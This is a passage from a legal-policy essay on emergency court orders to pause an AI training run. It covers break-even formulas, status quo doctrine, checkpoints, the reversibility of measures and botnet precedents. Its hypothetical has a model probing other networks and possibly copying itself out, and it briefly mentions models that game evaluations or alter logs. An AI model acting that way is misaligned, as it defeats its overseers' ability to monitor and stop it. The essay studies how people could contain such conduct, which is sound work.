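Suppose also that the harm the official fears would be $1 billion, roughly the property damage at which a risk starts to count as catastrophic under the FRONTIER Act. P is the chance that this harm will happen unless the company pauses. The two sides of the formula are equal when P = Hd ÷ (Hp + Hd). For the 48-hour pause, that is $12 million ÷ $1,012 million, or about 1.2 per cent. For 45 days, it is $270 million ÷ $1,270 million, or about 21 per cent.

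The company would say that rent is the least of its losses. While its chips are idle a rival may release a better model first and sign up the customers. If each day of delay costs the company another $50 million in lost competitive position, the answer changes:

| Length of pause | Rental cost | Break-even P | Rental cost plus lost position | Break-even P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **48 hours** | $12 million | 1.2% | $112 million | 10% |
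| **45 days** | $270 million | 21% | $2.52 billion | 72% |

An official who puts the danger at one in ten could therefore barely justify a two-day order on the company's figures, and could not justify a 45-day order on either set of figures. The rental price matters much less. Raising it from $2.50 to $4 an hour increases the two break-even figures for rental cost alone to only 1.9 and 30 per cent.

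The calculation does not account for the possibility that a pause may only postpone the harm. If the run restarts after two days with the same fault, the company has lost $12 million and nobody is safer. A short pause is valuable because engineers may use it to find and fix the fault. If they have an even chance of doing so in 48 hours, only half of the expected harm counts in favour of the order, and the break-even P roughly doubles to 2.3 per cent. When the government applies for a two-day pause, it should therefore state what it expects to learn in that time.

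*Preliminary Injunctions on a Blank Slate* (Bray 2026) treats learning as central, because judges can limit an interim order to a day or a week and revisit it as they learn more. Bray thinks that when an injunction is meant to keep the court's options open, judges should put less weight on predicting who will win, which they do badly at an early stage, and more on harm that the final judgment could not repair. That supports granting a short pause on fairly thin evidence and requiring much better evidence to extend it. Bray also warns judges against trying to prevent every interim harm, which weighs against pausing a training run at every alarm.

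Judges dislike putting numbers on an applicant's chances of winning. *American Federation of State, County and Municipal Employees v. Social Security Administration* (Heytens, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2026) concerned an injunction that kept staff of the US DOGE Service, a government efficiency office, away from people's Social Security records. An earlier panel of the same court had suggested that when an applicant must win on several independent issues, a judge should multiply the chances, so that a 75 per cent chance on each of five issues gives only about a 24 per cent chance overall. A majority of the full court rejected this, doubting that it is worth a judge's time to ponder whether a chance is 70, 75 or 80 per cent.

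The majority also pointed out that the issues may depend on each other, as they would in the night-time case. The official is right only if the model, rather than an engineer's script, was probing the machines, can get out, would then do serious harm, and would do so before a hearing. If each of these four conditions had an even chance and they were independent, the chance of all four would be about 6 per cent. But a model that has deliberately got out is more likely to do harm than one that has not, so 6 per cent is probably too low, and nobody could say by how much.

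The formula would probably be more useful to Congress than to a duty judge. Legislators have months to argue about the figures, and the pattern in the table holds even if the figures are considerably wrong. It suggests a low threshold for an order lasting two or three days and a much higher one for an order lasting weeks. The FRONTIER Act, a U.S. House of Representatives bill, already includes a similar test, though not for emergency orders. Its standard for how well a company must control catastrophic risk compares the model's expected benefits with its risks, taking into account the probability and size of both.

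### Which losses count

The H terms cover only irreparable harm, so the $12 million may not belong in the formula. Rent is about the easiest loss to repair, because an accountant can calculate it from the invoices. A private applicant for an injunction must normally post a bond to cover the defendant's losses from a wrongful order. As Bray explains, any loss the company could recover from the bond drops out of the comparison. Posner likewise took account of a $5 million bond in the stapler case.

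The federal government does not have to post a bond when it seeks a restraining order. Posner held that a distributor's loss was irreparable mainly because the manufacturer was insolvent and would never pay, and a company that cannot collect from the government is in much the same position as that distributor. Whether a company's rental costs count as irreparable harm would therefore depend on whether Congress provides for payment after a mistaken order.

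Lost competitive position makes a stronger case for irreparable harm, because nobody can know afterwards which customers the company would have won. Posner gave less weight than many judges do to the difficulty of measuring damages. He reasoned that an estimate is as likely to be too high as too low, so the injured party bears a risk but does not lose on average. A judge might also notice that much of what one AI company loses in a pause goes to its competitors. Those gains would not help a small company that went bankrupt during the pause, and Posner did count some of the costs of bankruptcy as harm.

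The government must meet the same strict standard. If the feared harm were $1 billion of damage to other companies' computers, one of the largest AI developers could probably pay for it, and a judge might call it repairable. Deaths are irreparable, and so is damage too large for any company to pay for.

The three judges who decided the question of harm in the Social Security case found that the privacy violation was probably repairable. The people affected might get damages, and a court could later order staff to destroy the data. A company's lawyer could likewise argue that if a training run produces a dangerous model, the harm is repairable while the model stays on the company's own machines, because a court can order the company to delete it at the end of the case. The official would need evidence of something that deletion could not undo, such as copies leaving the cluster or the model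 breaking into a hospital's network.

### Small chances of enormous harm

Many people who worry about AI fear losses far above $1 billion. If the harm were $1 trillion, a 48-hour pause costing $12 million would break even at a probability of about one in 83,000. If the harm were the death of everyone on Earth, almost any probability above zero would be enough.

No judge can tell overnight whether the chance of a disaster is one in 83,000 or one in ten million, and an applicant could always make up for weak evidence by describing a worse disaster. Philosophers call a version of this problem "Pascal's mugging", after a thought experiment in which an unarmed thief asks a man for his wallet and promises him an astronomical reward in return. The company could also exaggerate the stakes, by claiming that its model would have cured cancer two days sooner without the order.

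A court came close to facing the problem in *Sancho v. Department of Energy*. In March 2008, Luis Sancho and Walter Wagner asked a federal court in Hawaii to stop work on the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, until a further safety review was done. They feared it might create a black hole, or some other strange object, that would consume the planet. Physicists replied that cosmic rays had been causing similar collisions for billions of years without destroying the Earth or the stars.

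The judge dismissed the case that September without deciding who was right about the physics. The United States had paid less than a tenth of the collider's cost and did not control it, so its role was too small for the environmental law that Sancho and Wagner relied on to apply. In 2010, when the collider had already been smashing protons together for months, an appeals court agreed that the case could not go ahead, because a speculative fear was not an injury that lets a person sue.

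In *The Black Hole Case* (2009), the law professor Eric Johnson asked what a judge should have done if there had been no such way out. He argued that the usual tools fail. If the judge multiplies a tiny probability by the value of the whole world, the size of the harm determines the result. Expert witnesses don't solve the problem either, because a judge cannot follow the physics and nearly everyone who can has a career that depends on experiments like this one.

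Johnson suggested that a judge look instead at the people and institutions behind the assurance of safety. A judge can ask whether the theory might be defective, whether the safety work was careful, and whether those who did it were credulous, negligent or had reasons to be biased. In the collider's case, he noted, physicists first said such machines could not make black holes. When newer theories suggested they might, the main safety argument became that the holes would evaporate at once. After some doubt about that, researchers turned to evidence from dense stars. Each argument may have been sound, but a judge could reasonably ask why the argument kept changing.

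This approach is practical in an AI emergency because a judge could take up some of its questions within hours. The judge could ask whether the company's safety case assumed that the model had no network access, and whether the company quietly dropped that assumption after it proved false. The judge could also ask whether anyone without shares in the company has checked the work. The approach's weakness is that a biased expert can still be right; the collider, for example, has not destroyed the Earth.

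A law could also keep out the weakest cases by requiring facts about the particular run. Someone who believes that all advanced training carries a small chance of extinction could make that argument to Congress, which can restrict all of it. An emergency order should require evidence, perhaps from the engineer's logs, that this run has become more dangerous than others like it.

### The hydrogen bomb article

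In *United States v. Progressive* (1979), a judge acted on a modest chance of enormous harm. The government obtained a TRO on 9 March to stop *The Progressive* from publishing Howard Morland's article, and Judge Robert Warren granted a preliminary injunction on 26 March.

Warren thought the article might help a medium-sized country get a bomb sooner, though he did not think readers could build one from it. Government scientists and cabinet members swore that publication would be dangerous, while the magazine's experts swore that the important ideas were already public. Warren compared the two possible mistakes much as a judge using Posner's formula would. Wrongly stopping the article would seriously infringe the freedom of the press, but wrongly allowing it might lead to a nuclear war, which would make that freedom useless.

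The injunction lasted about six months. During that time, other people started to work out the secret themselves, and researchers found that the government had left relevant reports on the open shelves of a public library at Los Alamos. On 16 September another newspaper, the Madison *Press Connection*, published a letter from Charles Hansen, a computer programmer, with much of the same information. The government dropped its case the next day, and *The Progressive* published the article that November. Because the case had become moot, no higher court decided whether Warren was right.

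No country is known to have built a hydrogen bomb with the article's help, though Judge Warren could not have known that when he ruled in March. The more useful criticism is that the government's witnesses, though eminent and probably sincere, overstated how secret the information was. A judge who is told that an AI model has a uniquely dangerous ability should ask whether other models already have it.

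### The free-speech objection

Warren's order was a prior restraint: it stopped publication in advance instead of punishing it afterwards. American courts presume that prior restraints are unconstitutional. In the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, the government failed to stop newspapers from publishing a secret history of the Vietnam War. Justice Potter Stewart thought that a restraint would need proof of "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage".

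An AI company could argue that an order against a model is also a restraint on speech. Engineers write the training code, people use the model's answers to express themselves and to learn, and the Supreme Court has said the Constitution protects creating speech as well as distributing it. On this view, an order to pause training resembles an order to stop a printing press, and the official would have to meet Stewart's standard, which is far stricter than *Winter*.

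Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, accept part of this argument. They think the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms used in training, because people write and discuss them. They also think it protects what people write with a model's help. But they doubt it protects the weights, which are instructions to a machine that no human can read as an argument. In *Bernstein v. United States*, a case about encryption software, an appeals court drew a similar line between source code, which programmers read, and the machine-readable version.

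Mark and Scher add that courts have often upheld rules about what software does rather than what it expresses. Such a rule must serve an important government interest, and preventing a catastrophe would easily qualify. They are less confident about restrictions on research, because in September 2025 they could not point to any demonstration that AI had caused destruction on the scale of a bomb. The break-in at Hugging Face ten months later gave the government a better example of dangerous conduct to cite, but it was not a catastrophe.

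The objection seems weak against a two-day pause ordered because a model has been probing other machines. Breaking into computers is conduct, whether a person or a model does it. The objection would be much stronger if the government paused a run because of the opinions the model was learning to express, or barred the engineers from discussing what they had seen. An official can avoid most of the difficulty by stating the conduct that caused the alarm and leaving the company free to publish its algorithms and criticise the order.

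### Evidence by morning

The official would have a few hours to collect evidence, and most of it would probably be of four kinds.

Evaluation results come from the company's tests of what a model can do, such as whether it can break into a protected network. Results may already exist for an earlier checkpoint, so the official can get them quickly, but the model has kept changing since then. They can make a model look more dangerous than it is, because testers often push it hard to misbehave. For this reason, the U.S. House of Representatives bill excludes deception by a model during a test designed to bring it out from its definition of a "critical safety incident". Results can also make a model look safer than it is, if it recognises the test and behaves better than usual. A high score in hacking is also weak evidence of whether the model will use the skill.

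Logs are better evidence of what happened, since machines recorded them at the time and not for a lawsuit. But they seldom show why a machine made a connection. An engineer's forgotten script can leave the same trace as a model acting on its own, especially if both use the same account. The company also controls the logs and may hand over an unrepresentative part of them. In the worst case, the model has had access to them too and could have altered them.

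An engineer's statement can explain entries that an outsider would misread, but the engineer may have seen only part of the system or may have a grudge. The managers who disagree may have large holdings of company shares. In the Social Security case, Judge Harvie Wilkinson criticised a colleague for discussing a whistleblower's report that nobody had yet substantiated and that the government had had no chance to answer. He was objecting to an appeals court looking beyond its record, so his remarks do not rule out an emergency order based on such a report, but they are a good argument for holding a hearing very soon after the order.

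An outside assessor's referral is useful because the assessor knows the company's systems and does not work for it. But the assessor usually depends on the company for information and, under the FRONTIER Act, for payment. The bill also gives assessors a reason to be too cautious, and a sensible assessor would therefore report every doubt. Assessors can lose their licences if a model they approved turns out to be inadequately controlled, but they have a defence if they reported the problem and recommended a fix that the company failed to make.

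Different kinds of evidence are more convincing together, as long as they are independent. If the engineer, the assessor and the government's expert have all read the same forty lines of log, the official has three opinions about one piece of evidence. A firewall record from another company's machines would add more than a fourth opinion about the same log.

Sworn statements help because a person who lies in one can go to prison. They needn't delay the order, since federal law lets a witness sign a declaration "under penalty of perjury" without a notary. They work best for facts that a log can establish, because perjury law doesn't punish an engineer who is honestly mistaken about the goal of a model's behavior.

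An applicant under oath can still leave things out, so courts add a duty of disclosure when the other side is absent. In England, anyone who applies without notice must give "full and frank disclosure" of the important facts, including those that help the other side, and a judge can cancel the order if they don't. American rules of professional conduct require a lawyer in a hearing without notice to tell the judge all the material facts, favourable or not.

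Governments need this discipline as much as anyone. In the Social Security case, months after the trial judge ruled, the government filed a notice admitting that it had given her inaccurate information and that staff had shared data through an outside server without authorisation. Heytens and colleagues on the appeals court could not consider the notice, because they were limited to the record the trial judge had, so they left it to her.

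In the night-time case, the application should therefore include the engineer's reading of the logs and the managers' reasons for wanting to continue. If the engineer had raised two false alarms that year, the government should tell the judge. The judge might still grant a 48-hour order, and the company would find it much harder to claim the next day that the government had misled the court.

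## What preserving the status quo means for a training run

A judge who accepts the engineer's evidence still has to decide what the order should preserve. American courts usually say that an interim order preserves the status quo until they can decide the case. This is fairly easy to apply when the order stops somebody from cutting down a rare old tree, because the tree will otherwise stay much the same. It is harder to apply to a training run, which changes the model every few seconds or minutes until somebody stops it.

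### Which state of affairs counts

Courts generally define the status quo as the "last peaceable uncontested status" before the dispute, and can order someone to restore it. Using the situation on the day of the application instead would reward whoever acted first. For example, a neighbour who fenced off part of your garden last night could call the fence the status quo.

Judges can disagree about what the status quo was, as they did in the Tenth Circuit's *O Centro Espirita Beneficiente Uniao do Vegetal v. Ashcroft* (2004). A small religious group known as UDV held ceremonies in which it drank hoasca, a tea containing DMT, a hallucinogen that federal law bans. After the government seized a shipment of the tea, UDV asked for a preliminary injunction to stop it from enforcing the ban against the group's ceremonial use. UDV could argue that the status quo was its religious practice before the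 seizure, and the government could argue that it was the enforcement of the drug laws.

Judge Michael Murphy sided with the government on this point. UDV had told customs brokers that the tea was a health supplement and had asked its members not to talk about the ceremonies. Murphy thought nobody could establish a status quo in secret, so the court should look at the time when everyone knew, or should have known, the important facts. Judge Stephanie Seymour saw "competing status quos" and preferred to compare the harms on each side. Eight of the thirteen judges voted to uphold the injunction.

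Under Murphy's rule about secrecy, a company that kept training its model for three weeks after learning that the model was probing other machines could not present the resulting model as the status quo.

The definition affects how much the applicant must prove. Seven of the judges voted to keep a stricter test for orders that change the status quo. Under that test, the applicant must make a strong showing on both the merits and the balance of harms, and raising serious legal questions is not enough. The other six judges would have considered the status quo only as part of weighing the harms.

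### Orders that forbid and orders that compel

Lawyers call an order that forbids conduct "prohibitory" and one that compels it "mandatory". All thirteen judges wanted a stricter test for mandatory orders. One reason is that a court may have to supervise the work it has ordered, perhaps for months. It is usually easier to check that someone has not cut down a tree than that someone is repairing a house properly.

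A mandatory order does not always change the status quo. If a supplier has delivered goods every week for years and threatens to stop, an order to keep delivering compels the supplier to act but preserves the status quo. Murphy explained this with a distinction, taken from an earlier case, between a "condition of action" and a "condition of rest". A training run is a condition of action. An order not to continue it is prohibitory in form, but it interrupts something already happening.

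A government lawyer could word many AI orders as either commands or prohibitions. "Disconnect the cluster" compels an act and "do not run the cluster with an outside connection" forbids one, but engineers would respond to both in the same way. The amount of supervision an order needs is a better guide than its wording to whether it suits an emergency. Saving a checkpoint is a single act that engineers perform anyway, and somebody can confirm it by looking at the files. An order to "make the model safe" could require months of work and constant argument about whether the company had done enough. An emergency order should compel only acts that the company can finish, and someone else can confirm, within hours.

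### Does the phrase hide a choice?

The law professor John Leubsdorf argued in 1978 that a court interferes as much by ordering people to keep things as they are as by ordering a change. He proposed that courts instead compare possible mistakes, which Posner later turned into a formula. Leubsdorf still defended this approach in *Preliminary Injunctions* (2007). Thomas Lee, later a justice of Utah's supreme court, also criticised the status quo doctrine in a 2001 article for the *Washington and Lee Law Review*.

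In the night-time case, letting the run continue puts other people's networks at risk, and stopping it costs the company money. A judge who calls one of these outcomes the status quo has chosen which harm to risk without having to say why. Seymour shared much of this concern and quoted an earlier ruling that if the status quo is causing irreparable injury, the court must change it.

Judge Michael McConnell wrote the fullest defence of the doctrine in the Tenth Circuit case. He argued that a judge does not know before trial who is right, and so should avoid giving either side what it could get only by winning. In a dispute over land, courts will forbid the person in possession to ruin it but will rarely hand it to the other claimant. This argument suits a training run well, because a judge can stop the company from changing the model further without giving the government the weights.

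McConnell also argued that people feel a loss more strongly than a missed gain. He cited a study of duck hunters who would pay an average of $247 to keep a wetland undeveloped but would want $1,044 to give up an existing right to protect it. The company could make the same argument about losing a run it has already started. But the owners of the machines the model is probing could also lose something they already have, so the argument does not clearly favour either side.

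His point about disruption is weaker for AI. He wrote that if a court changes things by mistake, the parties have to adjust twice, once to the order and again when the court reverses it. That is a serious problem for a family that has to move out of a house and back, but engineers routinely stop and restart training runs.

Murphy added that a court is responsible for any harm that follows when it changes the status quo, whereas the harm under an order that preserves it comes from somebody else. That is a reason for judges to be modest, but if the model broke into a hospital's network while the judge was waiting for better evidence, the hospital would be harmed regardless of who was responsible.

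More recent scholarship suggests how to avoid the argument over definitions. Bray (2025), in *The Purpose of the Preliminary Injunction*, describes the injunction as a "hold in place" order, which stops the parties from undermining remedies the court may want to use later. Brooks (2023), in *Rethinking Preliminary Remedies*, argues that a court that will be able to reconsider its decision should, other things being equal, prefer a remedy whose effects it can reverse. He calls this flexibility "option value".

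Unlike Bray, Brooks thinks judges should not weigh the public interest at the preliminary stage, because doing so lets them replace the law with their own policy views. But either approach would help a judge who had to decide overnight about a training run. The emergency order should leave the decision-maker free, after a full hearing, to let the run resume unchanged, allow it to resume with new safeguards, send the model back to an earlier checkpoint, or end the project.

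### How a training run stops and starts again

A large run splits the model's state across thousands of accelerators. To pause the run, engineers let the software finish its current step, which takes seconds or at most a few minutes. The machines then write their parts of the state to storage, and the scheduling software ends the job. A careful team also checks that it can read the saved files before reusing the machines.

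The checkpoint has to contain the weights, the optimiser state (running averages that the software uses to decide how far to move each weight) and a record of how far the run has got through its training data. An order to preserve only the weights would keep the model but make it difficult to resume the run properly. For BLOOM, a model that the BigScience research collaboration trained in 2022, a full checkpoint took up 2.3 terabytes, about seven times as much as the weights alone.

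If someone stops the machines without warning, the run loses the work done since the last checkpoint, which on average is half the interval between checkpoints. BigScience saved a checkpoint every three hours, while DeepSeek reported in 2024 that it saved one every five minutes. At the rental price of $250,000 an hour used earlier, the average loss would be about $375,000 with BigScience's interval and $10,000 with DeepSeek's. If the company has time to save a new checkpoint first, it loses almost nothing.

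Large training runs routinely stop and restart. Meta reported in 2024 that training its largest Llama 3 model, on up to 16,384 accelerators, had stopped 466 times in 54 days, mostly because of hardware faults. The run still spent over 90 per cent of the time on useful training. ByteDance described another run that year, on more than 10,000 accelerators, that could return to its earlier progress within 15 minutes of a crash.

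Developers rarely publish such figures for their newest models. Bigger clusters have more parts that can fail, but their engineers therefore have more reason to make recovery quick.

Restarting after several days can be harder than recovering from a crash. Some machines may not come back on, and an engineer may have updated software that the run depends on. In reinforcement learning, the model may have been halfway through a task on another server, and the checkpoint does not record what has happened on that server since. The resumed run also won't exactly match the run that would have happened without the pause, because small differences in the arithmetic build up, but engineers would normally expect the resulting model to be about as good.

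The main cost of a planned pause is therefore idle hardware. In the earlier example, 48 idle hours cost $12 million in rent, many times more than a sudden stop would lose even with BigScience's interval. If the order covers only one run, the company can reduce that cost by using the accelerators for other work. If the order isolates the whole cluster, the company may have little other work to do there.

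### Three baselines for the order

The company would probably argue that the status quo is a run in progress, which has been training for weeks without objection, so an order preserving the status quo would let it continue. That order would protect the company's schedule and leave other people with all the risk. It would also fail to preserve the model in dispute. On the example cluster, nearly half the run would take place during a 14-day order. The company could arrive at the hearing with a more capable model, and the logs from the first night would come from an earlier version that behaved differently.

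Continuing the run is more reasonable if the evidence points to one particular danger. For example, if the only concern is the model's outside connections, the judge could let training continue without them. But reinforcement learning may depend on those connections, and the judge would have to be fairly sure that the engineers had found all of them.

The second possible baseline is the latest checkpoint. An order that freezes the run there preserves the company's work and gives both sides the same model to examine. The order favours the government while it lasts, since the company loses time and the government gets the pause it wanted. But the government does not get the weights, and the company can resume if the alarm proves false.

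Freezing the run preserves any fault already in the model. If the model learned on Tuesday to probe other machines, a checkpoint saved on Friday will still have that behavior, though it does no harm while the checkpoint is only a file in storage.

A checkpoint from before the trouble began comes closest to the courts' "last peaceable uncontested status". Engineers already go back to earlier checkpoints during training. When the error suddenly jumped while Google was training its PaLM model, published in 2022, the team returned to a checkpoint from about 100 steps before the jump and skipped some of the training data.

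Going back ten days would be a much larger step. Repeating those days of training would cost $60 million in rent at the earlier price, and the judge would be imposing that cost before anyone had proved that the model was dangerous. The judge would also need to know when the behaviour began, which may have been long before the first alarm. The engineers might need weeks to find out.

This baseline can still be better for the company than a long freeze. The company could train from the earlier checkpoint while keeping the later one in storage. If the alarm proved false, it could return to the later checkpoint, having lost only time. The two sides could agree to this at a hearing, or a law could name a suitable checkpoint in advance, such as the last one that passed a set of safety tests. Naming one in advance would also address McConnell's worry about property disputes, that people who expect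 to lose something will get as much out of it as they can beforehand. A company that expected an order would gain less by speeding up training if it knew it might have to return to an earlier checkpoint.

The latest checkpoint is the best baseline for the first order because the judge can use it without knowing when the fault began, and the company can resume training from it if there was no fault. Lawyers could still argue about whether freezing the run preserves the status quo. The government would say the last uncontested state was a model that stayed on its own machines, and the company would say it was a run in progress. Congress could avoid this argument by leaving "status quo" out of the law and telling the judge to preserve the latest checkpoint and the company's ability to resume from it.

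### Which measures can the company undo?

The table ranks six measures from easiest to hardest to undo, assuming each lasts a few days and the company saves a checkpoint first where it can.

| Measure | How to undo it | What the company or court may lose for good | What it may fail to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Throttling the run** | Restore full speed | Some training time | The model can still act, and training continues |
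| **Pausing with a checkpoint** | Reload the checkpoint and restart | Training time and half-finished tasks | Other copies of the model can still run |
| **Cutting outside connections** | Reconnect | Work and services that needed the connection | Training and use inside the cluster continue |
| **Suspending internal use** | Restore staff access | Staff time and delayed projects | The training run may continue |
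| **Powering down** | Restart the machines, then reload | Evidence in working memory, and some hardware | Copies on other machines can still run |
| **Deleting the weights** | Train a model again from the start | The model and the chance to examine it | Copies that have already left can still run |

The order of the first four is debatable because their effects depend on what else the cluster does. Cutting the connections of a cluster used only for training might do very little harm. If the cluster also answers questions from hospitals, a few hours without a connection could do harm that reconnecting it would not undo.

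Throttling would do little in the night-time case, since a slower model can still break into a network. It is more useful if the main worry is how capable the model will become before the hearing. At a quarter of normal speed, a 14-day order would allow only three and a half days' worth of training. The company could already throttle the run by assigning fewer accelerators to it.

An outside authority may one day be able to do more through the hardware itself. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes chips with tamper-proof limits on the number of operations they can perform, and suggests that large clusters could have a remote or automatic shutdown. These controls are meant to enforce an international limit on training, which would last much longer than a TRO. The paper acknowledges that not all the mechanisms are ready for use,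 particularly those that require hardware changes.

Saving a checkpoint and pausing the run stops the model in training, including anything it is doing as part of reinforcement learning. It does not affect copies the company made from earlier checkpoints. If employees are using one of those copies to write code or run experiments, the order may also need to suspend internal use, which could disrupt other projects that depend on that work.

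Powering down is more drastic because the machines lose whatever is in their working memory. That could include programs the model had started and connections it had open, which may be the best evidence of what it was trying to do. A sudden shutdown can also disrupt the electricity supply. Meta found that when its accelerators all started or stopped work together, the data centre's power demand could change by tens of megawatts in an instant. An official should normally ask for a power-down only if the company's controls no longer work, or if the company cannot stop the model any other way.

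The length of the order matters as well as what it requires, because a pause is reversible only if it is short. After six months, the engineers may have left and the accelerators may be in use for other work. The checkpoint would still load, but restarting the run might no longer be worthwhile.

In the night-time case, the judge should probably order the company to save a checkpoint, pause the run and cut the outside connections of the machines it was using. The pause stops the model from changing, and the isolation makes it harder for anything the model has left on those machines to communicate. If the engineer was wrong, the company can reverse both within hours of the hearing. The judge should add a power-down or a ban on internal use only if the evidence shows that the model could still do harm without them.

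### Why deletion does not fit

Deleting the weights would decide the case before the hearing. Courts are especially wary of an interim order that gives the applicant everything it could win at trial. In the Tenth Circuit case, Seymour would have limited this stricter treatment to orders with irreversible effects, such as an order to disclose confidential information. An order to delete the only copies of a model would meet even her narrower definition.

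The loss would also be very large if the alarm were false. Repeating the full 29-day run would cost about $174 million at the earlier rental price. The new model would not be an exact copy, so testing it could not show whether the first one had been dangerous. Without the original, the company might be unable to prove that the government was mistaken, and the government might be unable to learn how to recognise the same fault in another model.

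The best argument for deletion is that a dangerous model remains dangerous as long as somebody can run it. Someone could steal the stored checkpoint, or a manager could quietly restart it. The decision-maker can reduce these risks without destroying the model by requiring the company to encrypt the checkpoint and split the key with a court-appointed custodian, so that neither could decrypt it alone.

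Deletion would not help much in a worse emergency either. If the model had already copied itself to machines elsewhere, deleting the original would not affect the copies. If somebody were copying it at that moment, cutting the connection would stop the transfer and preserve the evidence. Isolation and a power-down could probably prevent any harm over the next few days that deletion could.

Deletion can be appropriate as a final remedy. In 2021 the photo app company Everalbum settled a Federal Trade Commission case over its use of facial recognition, and had to delete the models and algorithms it had developed with its users' photos. A court could require the same of a company with a dangerous model, but only after the company had a chance to examine and answer the evidence.

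## Writing the order and carrying it out within hours

By three in the morning, the judge in the night-time case may have decided to order the company to save a checkpoint, pause one run and cut the outside connections of the machines used for that run. The judge still has to write the order so that an engineer who has just woken up can follow it without a lawyer.

### The rule on wording

Anyone who disobeys a court order can face a fine or prison for contempt of court, so the order has to make clear what it forbids. Rule 65(d), in *Title VIII. Provisional and Final Remedies (Rules 64-71)*, therefore requires specific terms. An order to "stop all dangerous training" would be too vague, because the company and the government disagree about which training is dangerous.

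Orders about software are easy to word unclearly. Carl Zeiss Meditec, which makes equipment for eye doctors, accused its rival Topcon of taking trade secrets, and a California court granted a preliminary injunction. On appeal, Judge Richard Linn (2022) found that one paragraph left it unclear whether Topcon could keep using its own Harmony platform and a piece of decoding software. The appeals court cancelled that paragraph and told the trial judge to clarify it. An overnight order against "the model and related software" could well be cancelled for the same reason.

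The rule also binds outsiders only if they know of the order and are "in active concert or participation" with the restrained company. Informal notice, such as a telephone call, can be enough. A cloud company that read the order and then helped the developer move the training run to another building would be acting in concert. The order would not bind a university that was independently training a similar model, even if someone sent it a copy.

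People who are unsure whether an order covers them can ask the judge. In *One11 Imports v. NuOp* (2016), a federal court repeated an older ruling that judges may clarify an injunction to prevent "unwitting contempt". An emergency order should include a telephone number for such questions, since most will come in the first hour.

### Modified and derived models

Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act, a U.S. House bill, borrows much of this language. Its orders bind others who act "in concert or participation" with the developer once they have actual notice. But they also bind the developer's affiliates and successors, even if those parties don't know of the order. Unless the Secretary says otherwise, each order also covers two groups of models it does not name.

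One group is models made by modifying the named model, for example by training it further, compressing it or merging it with another. Extending the order to them seems necessary, because otherwise a company could adjust the weights slightly, rename the result and carry on.

The other group consists of models developed after the order arrives that learn "in substantial part" from the named model's outputs, weights or internal representations. These are a concern too, because experiments in 2025 showed that one model can pick up another's tendencies from training on its outputs, even when the outputs look harmless. But developers often use one model to write or grade training examples for the next. If the named model wrote a fifth of the examples for a company's next three models, it is unclear under the bill whether a fifth is "substantial". An order meant to pause one run could then be too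 broad, halting most of the company's development.

The extension also misses some models it probably should cover. If the order names only the latest checkpoint, a company could argue that it may keep using an earlier one from the same run, because the earlier checkpoint is not a modification of the latest. The extension also would not cover a model trained on the named model's outputs before the order arrived.

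The Secretary or a judge could fix both problems with an order that names the run and every checkpoint from it, and covers direct modifications from the start. The order could give the company 24 hours to list the models that learned from the run's outputs, and the hearing could decide which of them were dangerous enough to stop.

### Court orders against hijacked computers

Courts already issue emergency orders that require technical changes within hours. The closest precedents for isolating a cluster are cases against botnets, networks of infected computers that criminals control remotely. The defendants in these cases were anonymous and would not cooperate, so the courts had to direct their orders to third parties.

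Microsoft brought the first of them on Monday 22 February 2010, against a botnet called Waledac that it believed could send 1.5 billion spam emails a day. Judge Leonie Brinkema granted a TRO under seal. The order required VeriSign, which runs the .com registry, to temporarily turn off 277 domain names, according to Fox News' *Microsoft to deactivate botnet army*. The criminals used those domains to send instructions to the infected computers.

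Microsoft's lawyer Richard Boscovich explained in *DNS Abuse* that the company had four days to act before it had to notify the defendants, because a warning would have let them move the botnet and destroy evidence. Microsoft began notifying the domain owners that Thursday. Tim Cranton of Microsoft wrote at the time that most of the infected computers had by then lost contact with their controllers.

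The order did not stop the infected computers from passing instructions directly to each other, so Microsoft and outside researchers had to disrupt those connections separately. It also left the malicious software on the machines. One owner of a deactivated domain said he had done nothing wrong, according to The Domains' *Microsoft Gets Hundreds Of Domains Shut Down By A Federal Court* (2010). Still, the botnet did not recover, and seven months later Microsoft's *R.I.P. Waledac* (2010) reported no new infections.

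The Justice Department went further in April 2011 against Coreflood, which had infected hundreds of thousands of computers to steal financial information. On 12 April a federal court in Connecticut granted a TRO, and the government seized five of the botnet's servers the same day under separate warrants. It also started two substitute servers, which responded to infected computers' requests for instructions with a command to stop running Coreflood.

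This worked partly because Coreflood was old and, unlike many newer botnets, did not check who was sending its commands, according to Virus Bulletin's *Department of Justice shuts down Coreflood botnet* (2011). The command lasted only until the computer was restarted, so the servers had to keep repeating it. The U.S. *Government's Supplemental Memorandum in Support of Preliminary Injunction* (2011) describes a hospital network where about 2,000 of 14,000 computers were infected. Because the software had stopped, the hospital's staff could investigate and make repairs without data leaking out.

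The follow-up order, the U.S. District Court for the District of Connecticut's *Preliminary Injunction* (2011), is a good model of precise drafting. It is eight pages long, plus a list of the domains. It names the officials who must carry it out (the US Marshals, with the FBI's help if needed) and gives the exact internet addresses to which companies must redirect traffic. The government could send the stop command only to computers reasonably believed to be in the United States. It could keep the address, port and time of each contact, but none of the other data the infected computers sent. The judge also recorded the time she signed, to the minute.

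In December 2024 Microsoft used a similar method in a case about AI. It sued ten unnamed people in a federal court in Virginia, accusing them of using access keys stolen from customers to reach AI models that Microsoft hosts, then selling that access with software to bypass the models' safety limits. Microsoft could cancel the stolen keys itself, but it needed the court's permission to seize a website central to the scheme. It had seized the site by the time the case became public in January 2025.

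The order came about five months after Microsoft discovered the thefts, so the preparation took far longer than the seizure. Microsoft said people in the group reacted by deleting web pages and code. An order to preserve evidence has little effect on anonymous defendants, but an AI company with a head office and a general counsel would find it much harder to ignore.

A fourth case shows how such an order can harm bystanders. In June 2014 Microsoft obtained control of 23 domain names belonging to No-IP, a service that lets people reach home computers and small websites whose internet addresses keep changing. Boscovich wrote that criminals frequently used the service to infect victims. Microsoft had meant to leave legitimate users connected, but a technical error cut many of them off. The digital-rights group EFF pointed out that millions of innocent people relied on No-IP, and that nobody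 had warned No-IP beforehand. Microsoft began returning the domains two days later, and accepted in a settlement that No-IP's owner had not knowingly been involved in the abuse.

### A sample order

The draft below would suit the night-time case. It assumes Congress has given a duty judge the power to issue such an order and to bind the companies that supply the machines. All names are invented.

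> **Order to isolate cluster C and pause training run 17**
>
> The court issued this order at 3:40 a.m. on Tuesday 9 March. It expires at noon on Thursday 11 March.
>
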